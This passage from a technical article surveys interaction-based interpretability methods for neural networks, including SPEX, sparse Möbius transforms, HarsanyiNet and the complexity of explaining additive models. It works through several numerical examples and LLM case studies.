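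### Orders that a search can miss

Kang and colleagues limited SPEX to interactions among at most five inputs because most of the interactions they saw had fewer than five members. But a decoder that corrects five errors can't return a set of six, and it tolerates fewer wrong signs for larger sets. SPEX is therefore more likely to miss a set of five than an equally strong pair, so it would tend to find more pairs than sets of five even in a network with equal numbers of strong ones. Raising the limit to ten would roughly double the number of masked outputs, so it is feasible to test for this bias directly.

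High faithfulness doesn't rule out larger interactions. Suppose a network computes an AND of six inputs. The Fourier coefficient of all six inputs accounts for only 1/63 of the variance, so a surrogate with every smaller set reaches an R squared of 0.98. Kang and colleagues suggest deriving AND interactions from the surrogate, but here the result would be badly wrong:

| Order | Number of sets | True dividend | Dividend from the surrogate |
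|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The missing coefficient is only 1/64, but the conversion multiplies it by 32 for sets of five. A surrogate can therefore predict the model's outputs on half-masked inputs almost perfectly and still assign an interaction to the wrong sets.

An AND of ten inputs causes a different problem because its variance is spread evenly over 1,023 Fourier coefficients for non-empty sets of inputs. Sets of up to five inputs account for 62% of the variance, so the order limit alone would keep most of the function, but any 200 of the coefficients explain only 20% of the variance.

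Trees can represent interactions of any order if they are deep enough, and one of the settings that ProxySPEX tries doesn't limit their depth. But they have trouble finding an interaction when no smaller subset of its inputs has an effect. Butler and colleagues built a test function from the parities of ten random sets of five inputs, with no smaller effects, and the trees did poorly on it. No first split improves the fit, because masking any single input leaves the average output unchanged. SPEX is better suited to this function because it searches for sets of five inputs directly.

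Bare parities are also hard for networks to learn, as the staircase experiments showed, so this weakness of trees may matter less for explaining trained networks than SPEX's limit of five inputs per interaction. But Butler and colleagues measured the hierarchy with SPEX, so their results can't show whether sets of six or more inputs also have strong subsets.

### A direct search for AND interactions

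A search for dividends would need to find only one coefficient for an AND of any size. In 2024, Kang and several of the same colleagues proposed an algorithm for this search, a sparse Möbius transform. It assumed that the interactions lie in random, independent places, and it failed in practice because of noise. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption about places by using group testing, a way to find a few defective items by testing many at once.

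Masking a group of inputs removes the dividend of every set that contains any of them. The output drops by the sum of those dividends, and the remaining output is the sum of all the others. If either sum is zero, the algorithm discards all the sets in it. Otherwise it masks another group to split the sets further, until one set is left. It then subtracts that set's dividend from later outputs and searches for the next set.

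To find s interactions of at most d inputs each among n inputs, the method uses a number of masked outputs proportional to s·d·log(n/d). Erginbas and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of about log s. They tested the method on simulated outputs from real metabolic networks, treating each chemical reaction as an interaction among its compounds. The networks had 29 to 73 reactions among 485 to 1,877 compounds. The largest reaction involved 331 compounds, so its Fourier expansion would have 2^331 coefficients.

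Trained networks don't meet the algorithm's conditions, which are that outputs are exact and that no relevant group of nonzero dividends adds up to zero. In a network, many tiny dividends make nearly every total slightly nonzero, so the algorithm could discard almost nothing. Treating small totals as zero could make it discard strong interactions, because Zhang's group found that high-order dividends largely cancel one another. Erginbas and colleagues list both noise and cancellation as open problems.

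### Networks with readable interactions

The search is also unnecessary if a network is designed to keep interactions separate. In *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023), each hidden unit is an AND over a known set of inputs. A unit computes a weighted sum of earlier units and outputs zero if any of them is zero. Masking any input in its set therefore makes the unit output zero, and inputs outside the set have no effect on it.

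The final output is a weighted sum of all the units. A set's dividend is the total weighted output of the units that cover exactly that set, so one run gives every dividend and every Shapley value exactly. An earlier design, ShapNet, also gives exact Shapley values in one run, but only if each interaction involves few inputs, usually at most four. HarsanyiNet has no such limit, but it needs a separate unit for each nonzero dividend, so an OR of ten inputs would take at least 1,023 units. The method works only on networks built this way, so it can't be used to inspect an existing language model.

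Any-order neural additive models use a separate small network for each chosen group of inputs and add up the results. The groups are visible, as in the group-based models discussed earlier, but that doesn't make every question about the model easy to answer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) considers the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a classification when the other inputs vary within a given range.

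Finding which inputs explain a classification is fairly simple when the inputs don't interact. One computes how much each input could reduce the classifier's margin if it varied, then lets the inputs with the smallest reductions vary until the margin is used up. The inputs that remain fixed are the explanation. The number of calls to a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, grows only linearly with the size of the model.

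When inputs interact, the effect of freeing one depends on which others are free. The paper proves that the problem is then Sigma-2-P-hard, even if no interaction exceeds some constant order. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is which inputs to fix, and the responses are the values of the others. Under standard assumptions, the worst case takes exponentially many calls to the verifier, as it does for unrestricted networks. The theorem doesn't establish that pairwise interactions alone make the problem this hard.

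Two restrictions make the problem manageable again. One is to require a stronger guarantee, in which an input shared by several groups may take a different value in each. The groups can then be analysed separately, and any explanation that passes also satisfies the ordinary guarantee, but it may be larger than necessary. Suppose one group contributes −2 when a shared input is 0 and 3 when it is 1, while another contributes 3 when it is 0 and −2 when it is 1. Their total is always 1, but the stronger test also covers the case where the input is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, which gives −4, so it rejects a valid explanation.

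The other restriction is on which inputs interact. Linking all inputs that share a group must produce only small clusters. The method then finds the smallest ordinary explanation. On nine tabular datasets with pairwise models, its explanations were smaller on average than those from greedy searches. For home-equity loans, they contained 21% of the inputs, compared with 55% for the better greedy search, and took 12 minutes on average instead of 50.

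Clusters are harder to keep small as the order rises. On the bicycle data, accuracy increased from 0.916 with pairs to 0.930 with groups of up to four, but the search became much harder to complete. A model with a term for every pair of inputs forms one large cluster, so requiring small clusters excludes it even though its order is only two.

### Reading 200 interactions

Multiplying the Fourier coefficient of a set of k inputs by (−2)^k gives the set's joint effect, averaged over random choices of the other inputs. A person can interpret each effect on its own but can't mentally combine 200 of them, many of which involve overlapping sets of words. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are hard to parse, and neither group tested whether such a list helps people understand a model.

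The few strongest interactions SPEX finds can still be informative. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Over many examples, SPEX's ten strongest interactions also matched the marked sentences better than the ten strongest from two methods that score every set of up to three sentences.

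Such entries can also suggest experiments. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley is moving away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain the reader, who has not stretched. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem. For the Llama model, many words in the sentence about stretching had negative effects. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. This experiment is more convincing than the list because it changes the actual prompt.

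A computer can use all 200 entries at once. Butler and colleagues turn the list into an integer programme that finds which inputs to remove to change the output most. Solving it takes negligible time compared with running the language model. They applied the same method to 96 attention heads in three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the model's accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random subsets of heads, then used the fitted interactions to decide which heads to keep. On new questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen with single-head scores or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. The full list is thus more useful as a small model for answering specific questions than as an explanation to read in full.
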